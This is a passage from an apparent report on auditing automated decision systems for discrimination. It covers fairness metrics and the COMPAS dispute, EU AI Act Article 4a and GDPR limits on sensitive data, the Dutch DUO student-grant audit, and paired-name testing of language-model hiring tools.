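Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that choosing which variables to control for is a value judgement, much like the legal test of justification. They also warn that controlling for a proxy can mask a disparity. The choice therefore needs reasons from outside the data, such as how the company advertised the jobs and what the work requires.

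Pooling results across jobs can also conceal a gap. Suppose that 450 women apply for job A and the tool selects 144 of them (32%), while 50 women apply for job B and it selects 6 (12%). Overall, it selects 150 of 500 women, or 30%, the same rate as for men. Yet in each job, the selection rate for women is 8 percentage points lower than for men. The overall rates match because a larger share of women than men applied for job A, where applicants were more likely to be selected.

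Splitting the data also leaves fewer people in each comparison. Only 50 women applied for job A. If the tool had selected 14 of them (28%, compared with 40% of men), z would have been only 1.7. A provider that divides its data finely enough can make almost any gap statistically insignificant. One remedy is the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares the number of women selected for each job with the number expected if women and men were selected at equal rates, and adds up the differences across jobs.

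### Errors and the COMPAS dispute

Selection rates do not show whether the tool chose the right people. An auditor who knows what later happened to the people it assessed, or what was true of them all along, can also compare the tool's mistakes between groups. The best-known dispute about such comparisons concerns COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. It gave each defendant a score from 1 to 10, based partly on a questionnaire.

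In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. It matched them to court and jail records to see who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts scores of 5 and above as "higher risk". The base rate in the following table is the share of each group that was arrested again.

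| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Arrested again, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Not arrested again, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Not arrested again, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted property whom the system wrongly flags. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 805 (45%) as higher risk. The false negative rate is the share of people with the property whom the system misses. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the property. Calibration is similar but applies to every score instead of a single cut-off. Among people with a score of 7, for example, the same share of each group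 should be arrested again.

ProPublica concluded that the software was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk. The developer, Northpointe, answered that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica replied that this might satisfy judges, who were Northpointe's customers, but that defendants wrongly rated as future criminals would see it very differently.

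Both sides described the data correctly. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and that its precision was similar for both groups at cut-offs of 4 or higher. It also found unequal error rates across the whole range of cut-offs, so ProPublica's result did not depend on counting medium scores as higher risk.

The error rates matter in practice if courts treat people with high scores more severely. Suppose judges add six months to the sentence of everyone rated higher risk. By Chouldechova's method, the average difference in added time between Black and white defendants who are not arrested again is six months multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, that is about 1.3 months more for Black defendants.

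The data had flaws too. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in how ProPublica built its dataset had inflated the overall rate of reoffending. Correcting it lowered the rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changed precision, but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. A more serious problem is that the records show arrests, so someone who commits a crime without being arrested is counted as not reoffending. If the police watch one group more closely, its measured base rate will be too high, and readers could not detect this from any of the figures in the table.

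### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

Both sides could be right because of simple arithmetic. For example, a system might have a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, where the base rate is 50% in one group and 30% in the other.

In the first group, 500 people have the property. The system misses 40% of them and correctly flags the other 300. Those 300 must make up 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people in total, 200 of them wrongly. These 200 are among the 500 people without the property, so the false positive rate is 40%.

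In the second group, 300 people have the property, and the system correctly flags 180 of them. It flags 300 people in total, of whom 120 are mistakes. But these mistakes are now spread over 700 people without the property, so the false positive rate is only 17%. Chouldechova gives the general relationship:

false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)

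If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must also differ, unless the system never flags anyone wrongly. The difference in base rates explains much of the gap in the COMPAS data. With the precision and false negative rate that COMPAS had for white defendants, the higher base rate among Black defendants would alone have raised the false positive rate from 23% to 38%.

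A developer could instead make the error rates equal. If both groups in the example had false positive and false negative rates of 40%, the system would correctly flag 180 people in the second group and wrongly flag 280. Its precision would be 39% in that group, compared with 60% in the first. The developer might also have to use a different cut-off for each group, so that two people with the same score would be treated differently because of a protected characteristic. In the EU, that could itself be direct discrimination.

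In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the property get the same average score in both groups, and people who do not have it also get the same average score in both groups. All three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

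A short calculation shows why. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of people with the property, and y the average score of people without it. Calibration means that the group's average score equals its base rate, so p = px + (1 − p)y. Rearranging gives p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 1 and y is 0.

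The theorem applies to scores produced by any method, including human judgment. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can nearly meet all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. Better prediction reduces the conflict. In the example with base rates of 50% and 30%, raising precision to 0.9 and lowering the false negative rate to 0.1 would cut the false positive rates to 10% and 4%. The first group's rate would still be 2.3 times the second's, but far fewer people would receive a wrong decision.

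These results show that some measure will be unequal when base rates differ, but a system's gaps can still be larger than the arithmetic requires. The measured base rates may also be wrong, as with arrest data. An auditor should therefore ask how a provider measured the base rates before accepting them as an explanation for a disparity.

### Choosing a measure for hiring, fraud detection and credit

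A system usually cannot be equal across groups on every measure, so an auditor has to decide which errors matter most. That decision depends on whether selection helps or harms a person, and on whether anyone can find out what the right decision would have been.

In hiring, selection is a benefit, so the worst error for an applicant is a false negative, where the tool rejects a suitable person. But an employer rarely learns how well the people it rejected would have done. Selection rates are the best starting point because they can be compared without this knowledge, and the Court of Justice used a similar comparison of proportions in *Seymour-Smith*. If independent recruiters assess a random sample of applications without seeing the tool's scores, the auditor can also compare how often the tool rejects men and women whom the recruiters consider suitable. Bias in the recruiters' judgments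 would distort this comparison.

In fraud detection, being selected for investigation is a burden, and the false positive rate measures how often honest people bear it. Overall accuracy is a poor measure because fraud is uncommon. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, a system that never flags anyone is 98% accurate but catches no fraud. Suppose a system checks 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent, with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 40%. It flags 120 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones, so its precision, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, is only about 20%. Precision therefore matters too, and lower precision for one group can be a sign that the office investigates its members on weaker grounds. To estimate the false positive and false negative rates, the office also has to check some randomly chosen claims that the system did not flag.

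For credit, calibration is essential because a bank uses the estimated risk to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. If 10% of men but only 5% of women with the same score fail to repay, the women are being charged for a risk they do not pose. But calibration is not enough. In a district where half the residents have a 5% risk of default and half have 35%, a model that looks only at the postcode gives everyone a score of 20%, which is correct on average. A bank that refuses everyone above 15% will reject the whole district, including the half whose risk is only 5%. The auditor should also compare how often the bank refuses people in each group who would have repaid, although the bank has repayment records only for those it accepted.

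A system can also be well calibrated but predict the wrong thing. The American hospital software described earlier predicted costs with about the same accuracy for Black and white patients but underestimated how ill Black patients were. An auditor who measures errors only against what the system was built to predict cannot detect this kind of problem.

### Combined groups and repeated tests

Testing separately by sex and by age can miss a disadvantage to older women. For example, a tool might assess four groups of 250 applicants and select 20% of the younger men, 40% of the older men, 40% of the younger women and 20% of the older women. The selection rate is 30% for each sex and each age group, but older women are selected at half the rate of older men. According to Grazioso and colleagues, Kearns and colleagues named this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral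 districts to get a particular result.

Combined groups can be tested directly, but they quickly become very small. If a fifth of the company's 500 female applicants are over 50, and 15% of those are migrants, there are 15 older migrant women. If the tool selects 2 of them, the selection rate is 13%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 40%. Even six characteristics with only two values each produce 64 combinations.

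Kearns and colleagues dealt with small groups by weighting each disparity according to the group's size. This keeps unreliable figures from dominating the result, but it also gives little weight to severe harm to a small minority. Auditors can also collect data over several years, which the American Guidelines allow when numbers are small, but the figures may then mix different versions of the system. Whichever method an auditor uses, the report should show the number of people and the confidence interval for each combined group, so that readers don't mistake a lack of data for equal treatment.

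Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) note in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that developers often choose test data so that the shares of women and of each ethnic group match the whole dataset. Even then, the data can contain the wrong share of women from a particular ethnic group, which distorts the results for those women.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and the tool treats everyone alike, the chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 comparisons has to reach a z-score of about 3.0 instead of 1.96. The result in the original hiring example, with a z-score of 3.3, is still significant.

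The correction makes real disparities harder to find. The auditor would need about 1,630 people in each group, instead of 855, to detect the difference between 30% and 24% with the same power. A provider could add irrelevant comparisons to raise the threshold for the important ones. It is better to name a few main comparisons in advance, based on the law and known risks, and to treat unexpected gaps in other groups as possible disparities to check with new data.

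### The choice of measure under the AI Act

Neither the AI Act nor its 2026 amendment specifies how to measure bias. Grazioso and colleagues observe that this leaves the choice to providers, to technical standards and ultimately to those who interpret EU non-discrimination law. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the Act's requirement for an "appropriate level of accuracy". Annex IV requires a provider to list and justify its performance measures and to report accuracy for the relevant groups of people, but neither the Act nor existing technical standards specify which measure to apply to which use.

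Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that four apparently technical choices involve value judgements: which measures to use, how to balance them, what data to test on and what result is good enough. A single combined score can hide these judgements. The popular F1 score, for example, combines precision with the share of true cases that a system finds, so a reader cannot see whether false positives or missed cases are more common. The researchers expect the European standard now in preparation to set out how providers should select and document measures, but to leave the difficult choices to them.

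Grazioso and colleagues focus on decisions with more than two possible outcomes. Developers often reduce these to yes or no, which can hide a disparity. Suppose a bank gives 50% of men a cheap loan and 20% an expensive one, and refuses the other 30%. It gives 30% of women the cheap loan and 40% the expensive one, and also refuses 30%. A test of approval rates would show no gap, although women are twice as likely to get the expensive loan. Grazioso and colleagues have extended several common measures to such decisions and released software to calculate them.

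Researchers disagree about how much a standard could settle. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) treats the lack of specified measures as a critical shortcoming and proposes a framework of quantified fairness criteria. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on hiring software, argues, much as Wachter and colleagues do, that the measures help to identify risks but cannot decide the legal question. The positions are compatible if a standard specifies which figures providers must report and lets the courts decide how large a gap is acceptable.

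The COMPAS figures show why the required list should go beyond accuracy for each group. The software's predictions were correct for 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants. A provider that reported only those two numbers would have disclosed a gap of three percentage points, but not the 21-point gap in false positive rates.

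## Obtaining data on protected characteristics lawfully

To compare how often a hiring tool selects applicants of different ethnic origins, an auditor has to know each applicant's ethnic origin. Employers and software firms rarely have this information. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits collecting or using special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The prohibition is meant to stop companies from sorting people by these characteristics, but it can also prevent them from discovering that their software does so. Explicit consent is one exception, but people must be free to refuse it, and job applicants may fear that refusing will count against them.

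The prohibition does not cover sex and age, which are not special categories, as Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*. An employer can therefore usually compare men with women, or older with younger applicants, under the ordinary rules of the GDPR. A bias report may cover only sex and age because those data were easy to get, rather than because the risk of discrimination was greatest there.

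Deleting ethnic origin from a system's inputs does not remove the need for data on it, since other inputs may be proxies. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) explain in *Sensitive data, AI discrimination and the GDPR* that an auditor has to check whether inputs such as age or education are proxies for ethnicity by testing how well they predict it, which requires some data on ethnicity.

### What Article 4a allows

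The original AI Act contained an exception for bias testing in Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk systems. In 2026 the European Union replaced it with Article 4a. A provider of a high-risk system may now "exceptionally" process special categories of data as far as this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The provider must comply with the GDPR and also meet six conditions:

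- (a) other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for the purpose;
- (b) the provider limits re-use by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes);
- (c) the provider controls and documents access, and admits only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality;
- (d) no other party receives the data or has access to them;
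- (e) the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first;
- (f) the provider records why it needed these data and why other data would not do.

Condition (a) means a firm should not ask 10,000 applicants about their ethnic origin if it could test for bias using anonymous totals. Condition (e) protects the applicants but makes later checks harder. If the firm corrects its tool in March and deletes the data, nobody can repeat the test in September to see whether the correction worked or an update has undone it.

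The second paragraph of Article 4a extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The legislators included these other systems because they can also cause harm, for example when they score applications for permits or licences. The same six conditions apply, and the suspected bias must be likely to endanger health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

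This extension "does not create any obligation" to test. The provider of a credit-scoring system will have to look for bias from December 2027, and the legislators made the permission available earlier so that providers could prepare. Article 4a allows a bank that uses the system to test it for bias by ethnic origin, but does not require the bank to test or customers to disclose their origin. A bank that wants to test may therefore lack the data.

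### The data protection authorities' opinion

The European Commission's draft of November 2025 was looser than the final law because it allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data where "necessary" rather than "strictly necessary". The *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (January 2026) came from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. They supported the extension in principle because undetected bias may harm more people than the testing does. But they asked the legislators to restore strict necessity for everyone, and to limit the use of sensitive data in systems outside the high-risk list to cases where the risk is "sufficiently serious".

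The legislators restored the requirement of strict necessity and, after the EDPB and EDPS had asked for examples, added the example of permits and licences. They limited the kinds of bias that count but did not adopt the words "sufficiently serious". The EDPB and EDPS had also criticised the draft for leaving unclear whether it extended a duty to test or only a permission, and the final law extends only a permission. Both bodies stressed that data protection authorities would be the main supervisors of how companies use the sensitive data. A provider may therefore have to justify its test to one authority and the result to another.

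Opponents of an exception worry about the consequences of collecting the data. A presentation published by the French data protection authority, CNIL (2023), lists data leaks, unforeseen new uses and a "chilling effect" on people who know that an organisation records their ethnicity or religion. *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that organisations could abuse the exception and that data on ethnicity do not guarantee that a developer can build a fair system.

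The childcare benefits scandal supports both sides, since the benefits office misused data on nationality, but the equality body needed records of origin to measure the disparity. The objection that data do not guarantee a fair system is weaker, because even when the developer cannot remove a disparity, a deployer who knows about it may decide not to use the system.

### Whether an outside auditor may see the data

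The permission in Article 4a covers only providers and deployers, and condition (d) requires that the data are "not transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". The article does not mention auditors, so it is unclear whether they count as "other parties".

On a strict reading, the provider would have to assign people to groups, calculate the results and give the auditor only totals. An employer that had asked applicants about their ethnic origin could not send the answers to the firm that built its hiring tool. The broad wording favours this reading, and the EDPB and EDPS repeat in their opinion the principle that exceptions for sensitive data should be narrow, which also supports it. However, the auditor would have to trust the provider's labels and arithmetic, which an audit should check.

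A more permissive reading relies on the GDPR's distinction between a third party and a processor, which is a company that handles data on another's behalf and under its instructions, as a payroll firm does. On this reading, an auditor whom the provider hires as a processor would not be an "other party". Condition (c) offers some support, because it gives "authorised persons" access to the data without requiring them to be employees. But the legislators wrote "other parties" instead of the GDPR's defined term, "third party". Hiring the auditor as a processor would also weaken its independence, since a processor may use the data only as the provider instructs. A provider could, for example, allow a comparison by ethnic origin but not by religion.

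Another reading is that condition (d) applies only to data that a provider or deployer processes under Article 4a. The AI Act otherwise leaves the GDPR unchanged, so a body with a separate legal basis for holding data on origin, such as a national statistics office, could still use those data. The provider would send its decisions to that body, which would add each person's origin and return totals. The provider would never hold the sensitive data, so it would have none to share. A private audit firm will rarely have such a legal basis.

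Official guidance may settle whether auditors are allowed to see individual records. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported in 2026 that the European Commission and the EDPB were preparing joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR, which would cover bias detection. Unless such guidelines, a court or an amendment makes clear that auditors may see these records, the safest audit design is one that does not require access to them.

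### Asking people about themselves

Asking people in a voluntary survey which group they belong to is more reliable than guessing from their names. The main difficulty is that those who answer may differ from those who do not. Suppose a tool selects 300 of 1,000 majority applicants and 200 of 1,000 minority applicants, and the employer then surveys them all. Among minority applicants, 60% of those selected reply but only 30% of those rejected, perhaps because the rejected applicants distrust the employer. That gives 120 selected and 240 rejected respondents, an apparent selection rate of 33%. If majority applicants are equally likely to reply whatever the outcome, their rate stays at 30%, and the tool appears to favour the minority.

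An employer can reduce this problem by asking everyone before the decision and keeping the answers away from recruiters. The auditor can also compare the selection rate among respondents with the rate among all applicants, which the employer knows. A large difference suggests that the survey is unreliable, but a small one does not rule out errors that cancel out.

### Guessing from names and postcodes

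When nobody has asked people about their origin, an auditor can estimate it from their first name, surname or postcode. Data protection law still applies, because the GDPR also covers data that reveal a special category. The estimates also introduce errors, which usually make gaps between groups look smaller.

Suppose a tool selects 30% of majority applicants and 20% of minority applicants, and a fifth of the people in each labelled group really belong to the other one. The measured rates are:

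labelled majority: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 28%

labelled minority: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 30% = 22%

The measured gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6, and the impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.79. If a quarter of the people in each group were mislabelled, the ratio would be 0.82, and the tool would pass the American four-fifths test. The auditor also needs nearly three times as many people, because a 6-point gap is harder to distinguish from chance than a 10-point gap.

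In general, if *a* is the share of wrong labels in one group and *b* the share in the other, then:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − *a* − *b*)

An auditor who knows *a* and *b*, for instance from surveying a random sample of the people concerned, can reverse the calculation. Here, dividing 6 by 0.6 gives the true gap of 10.

A method that labels most people correctly can still label a small minority badly, and a provider that reports only "90% accuracy" does not disclose this. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, and the method correctly identifies 90% of each group. It labels 90 minority applicants correctly but also labels 90 of the 900 majority applicants as minority. Half of the people labelled as minority then belong to the majority, so a true gap of 10 percentage points between the groups appears as about 5.

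The correction also assumes that the tool treats mislabelled people like the rest of their true group. This assumption fails if the tool responds to the same clue that the auditor uses to infer group membership. For example, a tool might select 30% of applicants with majority-sounding names and 20% of those with minority-sounding names, whatever their actual origin. If a fifth of each group have names typical of the other, the true selection rates by origin are 28% and 22%, so comparing applicants by name overstates the gap between ethnic groups. The result would still be useful evidence that the tool penalises certain names.

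### Statistics offices, encryption and synthetic data

One way to avoid guessing is to let a neutral organisation, such as a national statistics office, hold the sensitive data. *Fairness versus privacy* calls this the trusted third party approach. The organisation runs the analysis itself and shares only the results. This can cover everyone in a system's records, including people who would never answer a survey. But a statistics office can add only what its registers contain, and a register of birthplaces does not show religion or sexual orientation.

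With secure computation, two organisations can calculate a result together without showing each other their data. In one version, a statistics office gives an employer an encrypted 1 for each applicant from a minority and an encrypted 0 for everyone else. The employer cannot read these numbers but can add them up, still encrypted, for the applicants it selected. It sends the sum back to the office, which decrypts only the total and does not learn who was selected. The employer does not learn anyone's origin. The two organisations still have to match their records correctly, and mistakes are hard to spot when nobody can inspect the combined data. On a cautious reading, sending encrypted origins might also count as transmitting them under condition (d).

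Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. They can help a developer to practise a test or see how a system responds to invented applicants, but they cannot show what the system did to real people. The software that generates them must learn relationships, such as the one between ethnicity and postcode, from real data. The closer the imitation, the more it may reveal about individuals, a trade-off described as "not ideal" in the presentation published by CNIL. A poor imitation may not contain the disparity that the auditor is looking for.

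### The audit of the Dutch student-grant checks

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant than those who live at home. From 2012 to 2023 the education agency, DUO, used a scoring system to look for students who had only pretended to move out. The system's developers relied on "experiences" and "common sense", according to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024). Students received between 0 and 180 points based on their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents scored higher. Officials then chose whom to check from a list for each region, usually with an unannounced home visit. If DUO decided that a student did not live at the registered address, it reclaimed the extra money and could impose a fine.

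DUO did not record students' origin, and outsiders again raised concerns about discrimination. According to the first report on the case by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias, journalists reported in 2023 that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had represented in these cases had a migration background. The figure was alarming but inconclusive, because students who hire a lawyer may differ from others whom DUO checked. In June 2023 the education minister suspended the scoring system. DUO commissioned Algorithm Audit to investigate, and the ministry commissioned the consultancy PwC.

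PwC had only migration statistics for postcodes, and it could not establish with certainty whether DUO had treated equal cases equally. The ministry nevertheless acknowledged that students had been more likely to get a visit if their surnames did not sound Dutch or they lived in neighbourhoods with many migrants (Times Higher Education, *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*). On 1 March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination.

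Better data arrived two months later from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office. DUO had sent the office its records, and the office had added the countries where students and their parents were born. It returned only counts, for 1,401 groups such as "vocational students aged 19 or 20", rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. The counts covered more than 300,000 students, and neither DUO nor the auditors learned any individual's origin. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (May 2024) tracks these students through each step of the process. The table below shows the results for 2014, and its last column compares students of non-European background with students of Dutch origin.

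| Step in 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European background | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% | – |
| Rated high risk by the scoring system | 42,800 | 36.0% | 2.0 |
| Selected for a check by officials | 2,810 | 63.2% | 6.2 |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% | 3.0 |

The officials' selection added more to the disparity than the scores did. Even among students the system rated high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but the cause of this disparity was outside its remit. DUO's instructions may have contributed, for example by exempting student houses from visits.

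Type of education and distance also acted as proxies. In 2014, 63% of students at the lowest vocational levels had a non-European background, compared with 13% of university students. The share was 42% among students who lived within a kilometre of their parents but in a different postcode, and 11% among those who lived more than 50 kilometres away. Age had the opposite effect, because students with a non-European background were older on average and older students scored lower, but this was not enough to offset the other two effects.

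In 2019, a test of the scores alone would not have revealed the problem. Students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely to be rated high risk as students of Dutch origin, but officials selected them 3.6 times as often. The system gave no usable score to students whose parents' address was unknown, and about 71% of these students had a non-European background. If students without a usable score are excluded, Algorithm Audit's counts imply that the system rated about 48% of students with a non-European background as high risk, compared with 34% of everyone else.

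The audit could not establish whether some groups misused the grant more often. In 2014, 86% of the students whom DUO found to have misused it had a non-European background. Based on the published counts, DUO found misuse in about 60% of its visits to students with this background and in about one in six visits to everyone else. Misuse may have been more common among the former, but DUO had made these findings itself, under a law that had lowered its burden of proof, and students won one in four of the court cases, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. DUO had also checked some students at random, but the sample was too small for a fairer comparison.

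Holstege and colleagues later examined whether an auditor could have found the disparity without data on origin. Their software sorted the 2014 students into clusters by education, age and distance, repeatedly splitting the cluster in which risk ratings varied most. It produced three clusters, in which the system had rated 3%, 19% and 50% of students as high risk. Using the counts from Statistics Netherlands, the researchers estimated that 10%, 17% and 41% of the students in these clusters had a non-European background.

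The clusters therefore pointed to the right groups, but this was a fairly easy test because the risk score depended only on the three characteristics that the software used to form the clusters. The software was almost bound to find groups with different scores. Only the official counts showed that these groups also differed in origin. The researchers recommend the method as a starting point for human experts when data on origin are unavailable, not to establish discrimination.

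The official counts had limits too. They did not identify students whose grandparents had migrated, and birthplace is not the same as ethnic origin, a distinction the Court of Justice drew in *Jyske Finans*. Algorithm Audit relied on records DUO had supplied to Statistics Netherlands and could not guarantee that they were complete. The audit was possible only because DUO cooperated, after the press had exposed the problem.

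In October 2024 a district court annulled a decision against a student because DUO had used a discriminatory profile to select the student for investigation. The next month the minister announced that DUO would reverse all decisions based on the system and repay the affected students. Holstege and colleagues put the compensation plan at €61 million. The Dutch data protection authority also found that DUO had broken the GDPR by distinguishing between students without an objective justification. According to DataGuidance, DUO selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022.

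Amnesty International welcomed the repayments but criticised the official investigations because none had fully tested whether each criterion could be justified or examined discrimination against vocational students as a socio-economic group. It warned that this left the standards for such systems unclear while the ministry was planning a new system. Amnesty also pointed out that a simple points system like DUO's might not count as an AI system under the AI Act.

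## Testing a system from outside, with more or less access

Outsiders often have less access than DUO gave Algorithm Audit. The table below lists the main ways to test a system, ordered by how much access the auditor needs.

| Method | Access needed | What it can prove | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics on real decisions | Records of outcomes and of people's groups, but not the software | That groups fared differently in practice, and by how much | The cause of the gap, and anyone who never applied | Obtaining sensitive data lawfully |
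| Paired applications | What any applicant has | That a trait changed how the system treated otherwise identical people | Rules that harm a group through real differences, such as career breaks | Often thousands of invented applications |
| Repeated queries | An account or test interface that returns the output | How the output responds to each input | How common each kind of applicant is, and what staff do with the output | Little per query, but the provider can limit or block them |
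| Inspection of the model, training data and documents | The provider's cooperation or a legal order | Why the output differs, and what the developers knew | How people use the system in practice | Expert time and secure handling |

These methods detect different kinds of discrimination. Suppose a hiring tool deducts ten points for a career break, which 30% of female applicants and 5% of male applicants have taken. Women then lose three points on average, and men lose half a point. In a paired test, the two applications differ only in the applicant's sex, so either both contain a career break or neither does. The tool therefore scores them equally, and only statistics on real applicants would reveal the gap. If a tool passes a paired test, its provider has some evidence against direct discrimination, but almost none against indirect discrimination.

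### Designing a paired test

Economists developed paired tests to study employers. They send out invented applications with equal qualifications under different names and count the replies. In an American experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, as Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues report in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026). An auditor can send such applications directly to the software, or send them to a real employer to test the software and the recruiters together.

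The auditor first needs a way to signal the protected characteristic to the system. Names are the usual choice, but they also suggest income, education and citizenship, so a system that penalises certain names may not be reacting to ethnic origin. Using many names prevents a few unusual ones from skewing the result. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names for each group.

Names must also suit the country. American lists of Black and white names cannot reveal discrimination against Roma or Turkish applicants. In India, researchers vary names by caste, and *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes conflicting results. One study found that language models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often, while another changed the names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect.

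The rest of the application should stay the same, but this is hard if the auditor also wants to signal the applicant's group realistically. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. They also described the women with words such as "empathetic" and the men with words such as "decisive". Language models estimated higher salaries for the men, so the researchers had to find out whether sex or the adjectives caused this.

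They therefore repeated the test on 300 CVs with the same descriptions for both sexes. The name, title and pronouns alone still raised the estimates for men in three of four models when the model acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when it acted as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap, and the adjectives accounted for the rest.

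A nameless version of the same CV is a useful control. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models scored CVs lower when they had any name, male or female, while others scored them higher. Comparing only men with women would not reveal this effect.

If a system ranks several applicants at once, the auditor also has to vary their order. Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested five recent language models and found that applicants gained 0.11 places on average from being listed first, an effect at least comparable to any effect of race it measured.

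### How many pairs a test needs

Only pairs in which the two applications get different decisions carry information about a gap. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave an OpenAI model from 2023, GPT-3.5, 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name. In 953 pairs the model accepted only the applicant with a typically white name, and in 443 only the one with a typically Black name. In the other 22,628 it treated both alike. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance:

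(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

To plan a test with 80% power, an auditor can use an approximate formula:

pairs needed ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of pairs with different decisions / gap²

If 6% of matched pairs get different decisions, the auditor needs about 1,180 pairs to detect a gap of 2 percentage points. Detecting the same gap between two unmatched groups takes about 9,800 people in each group if the system selects about half of all applicants.

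The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues used four pairs for each job advertisement, and a model may react similarly to all four. They therefore calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole advertisements instead of single pairs.

### Why a null result may only mean a weak signal

A test can also find no gap because the system failed to detect which group the applicant was meant to belong to. Keita and colleagues checked for this by asking four models to identify the applicant's ethnic group in 504 applications. The models recognised Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants as intended at least 98.5% of the time, but Native American applicants only 48% of the time. If a model penalises only the applicants whose origin it recognises, a true penalty of 4 percentage points for Native Americans would appear as 1.9 points. The test might miss this penalty, although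 the model would still apply it to a real applicant whose origin was obvious.

Researchers can check a test's sensitivity by adding a known disparity to the results and seeing whether the test detects it. When Vohra and Ravikiran added a disparity of 0.50, their test measured 0.48. When they added 0.10, it measured 0.08, but the confidence interval included zero. Their test was reliable for large disparities but much less reliable for the small ones that researchers disagree about.

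An auditor can also decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then test whether the data rule out a gap of that size. Vohra and Ravikiran set the limit for rankings at 0.067 places, the largest such disparity in an earlier study. With extra data, they could rule out a penalty of that size in hiring. They found no gap in lending or medical triage, but the test was too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size there.

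In *First, Do No Harm (with LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2025) asked five models to diagnose ten real patients, changing only the patient's race. They repeated each request ten times because a model can answer the same question differently. They then ranked the models partly by their average p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and treated higher values as a sign of less bias. This is a common mistake. A high p-value may only reflect a lack of data, and they had just ten answers per version.

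### What studies of CV-ranking language models have found

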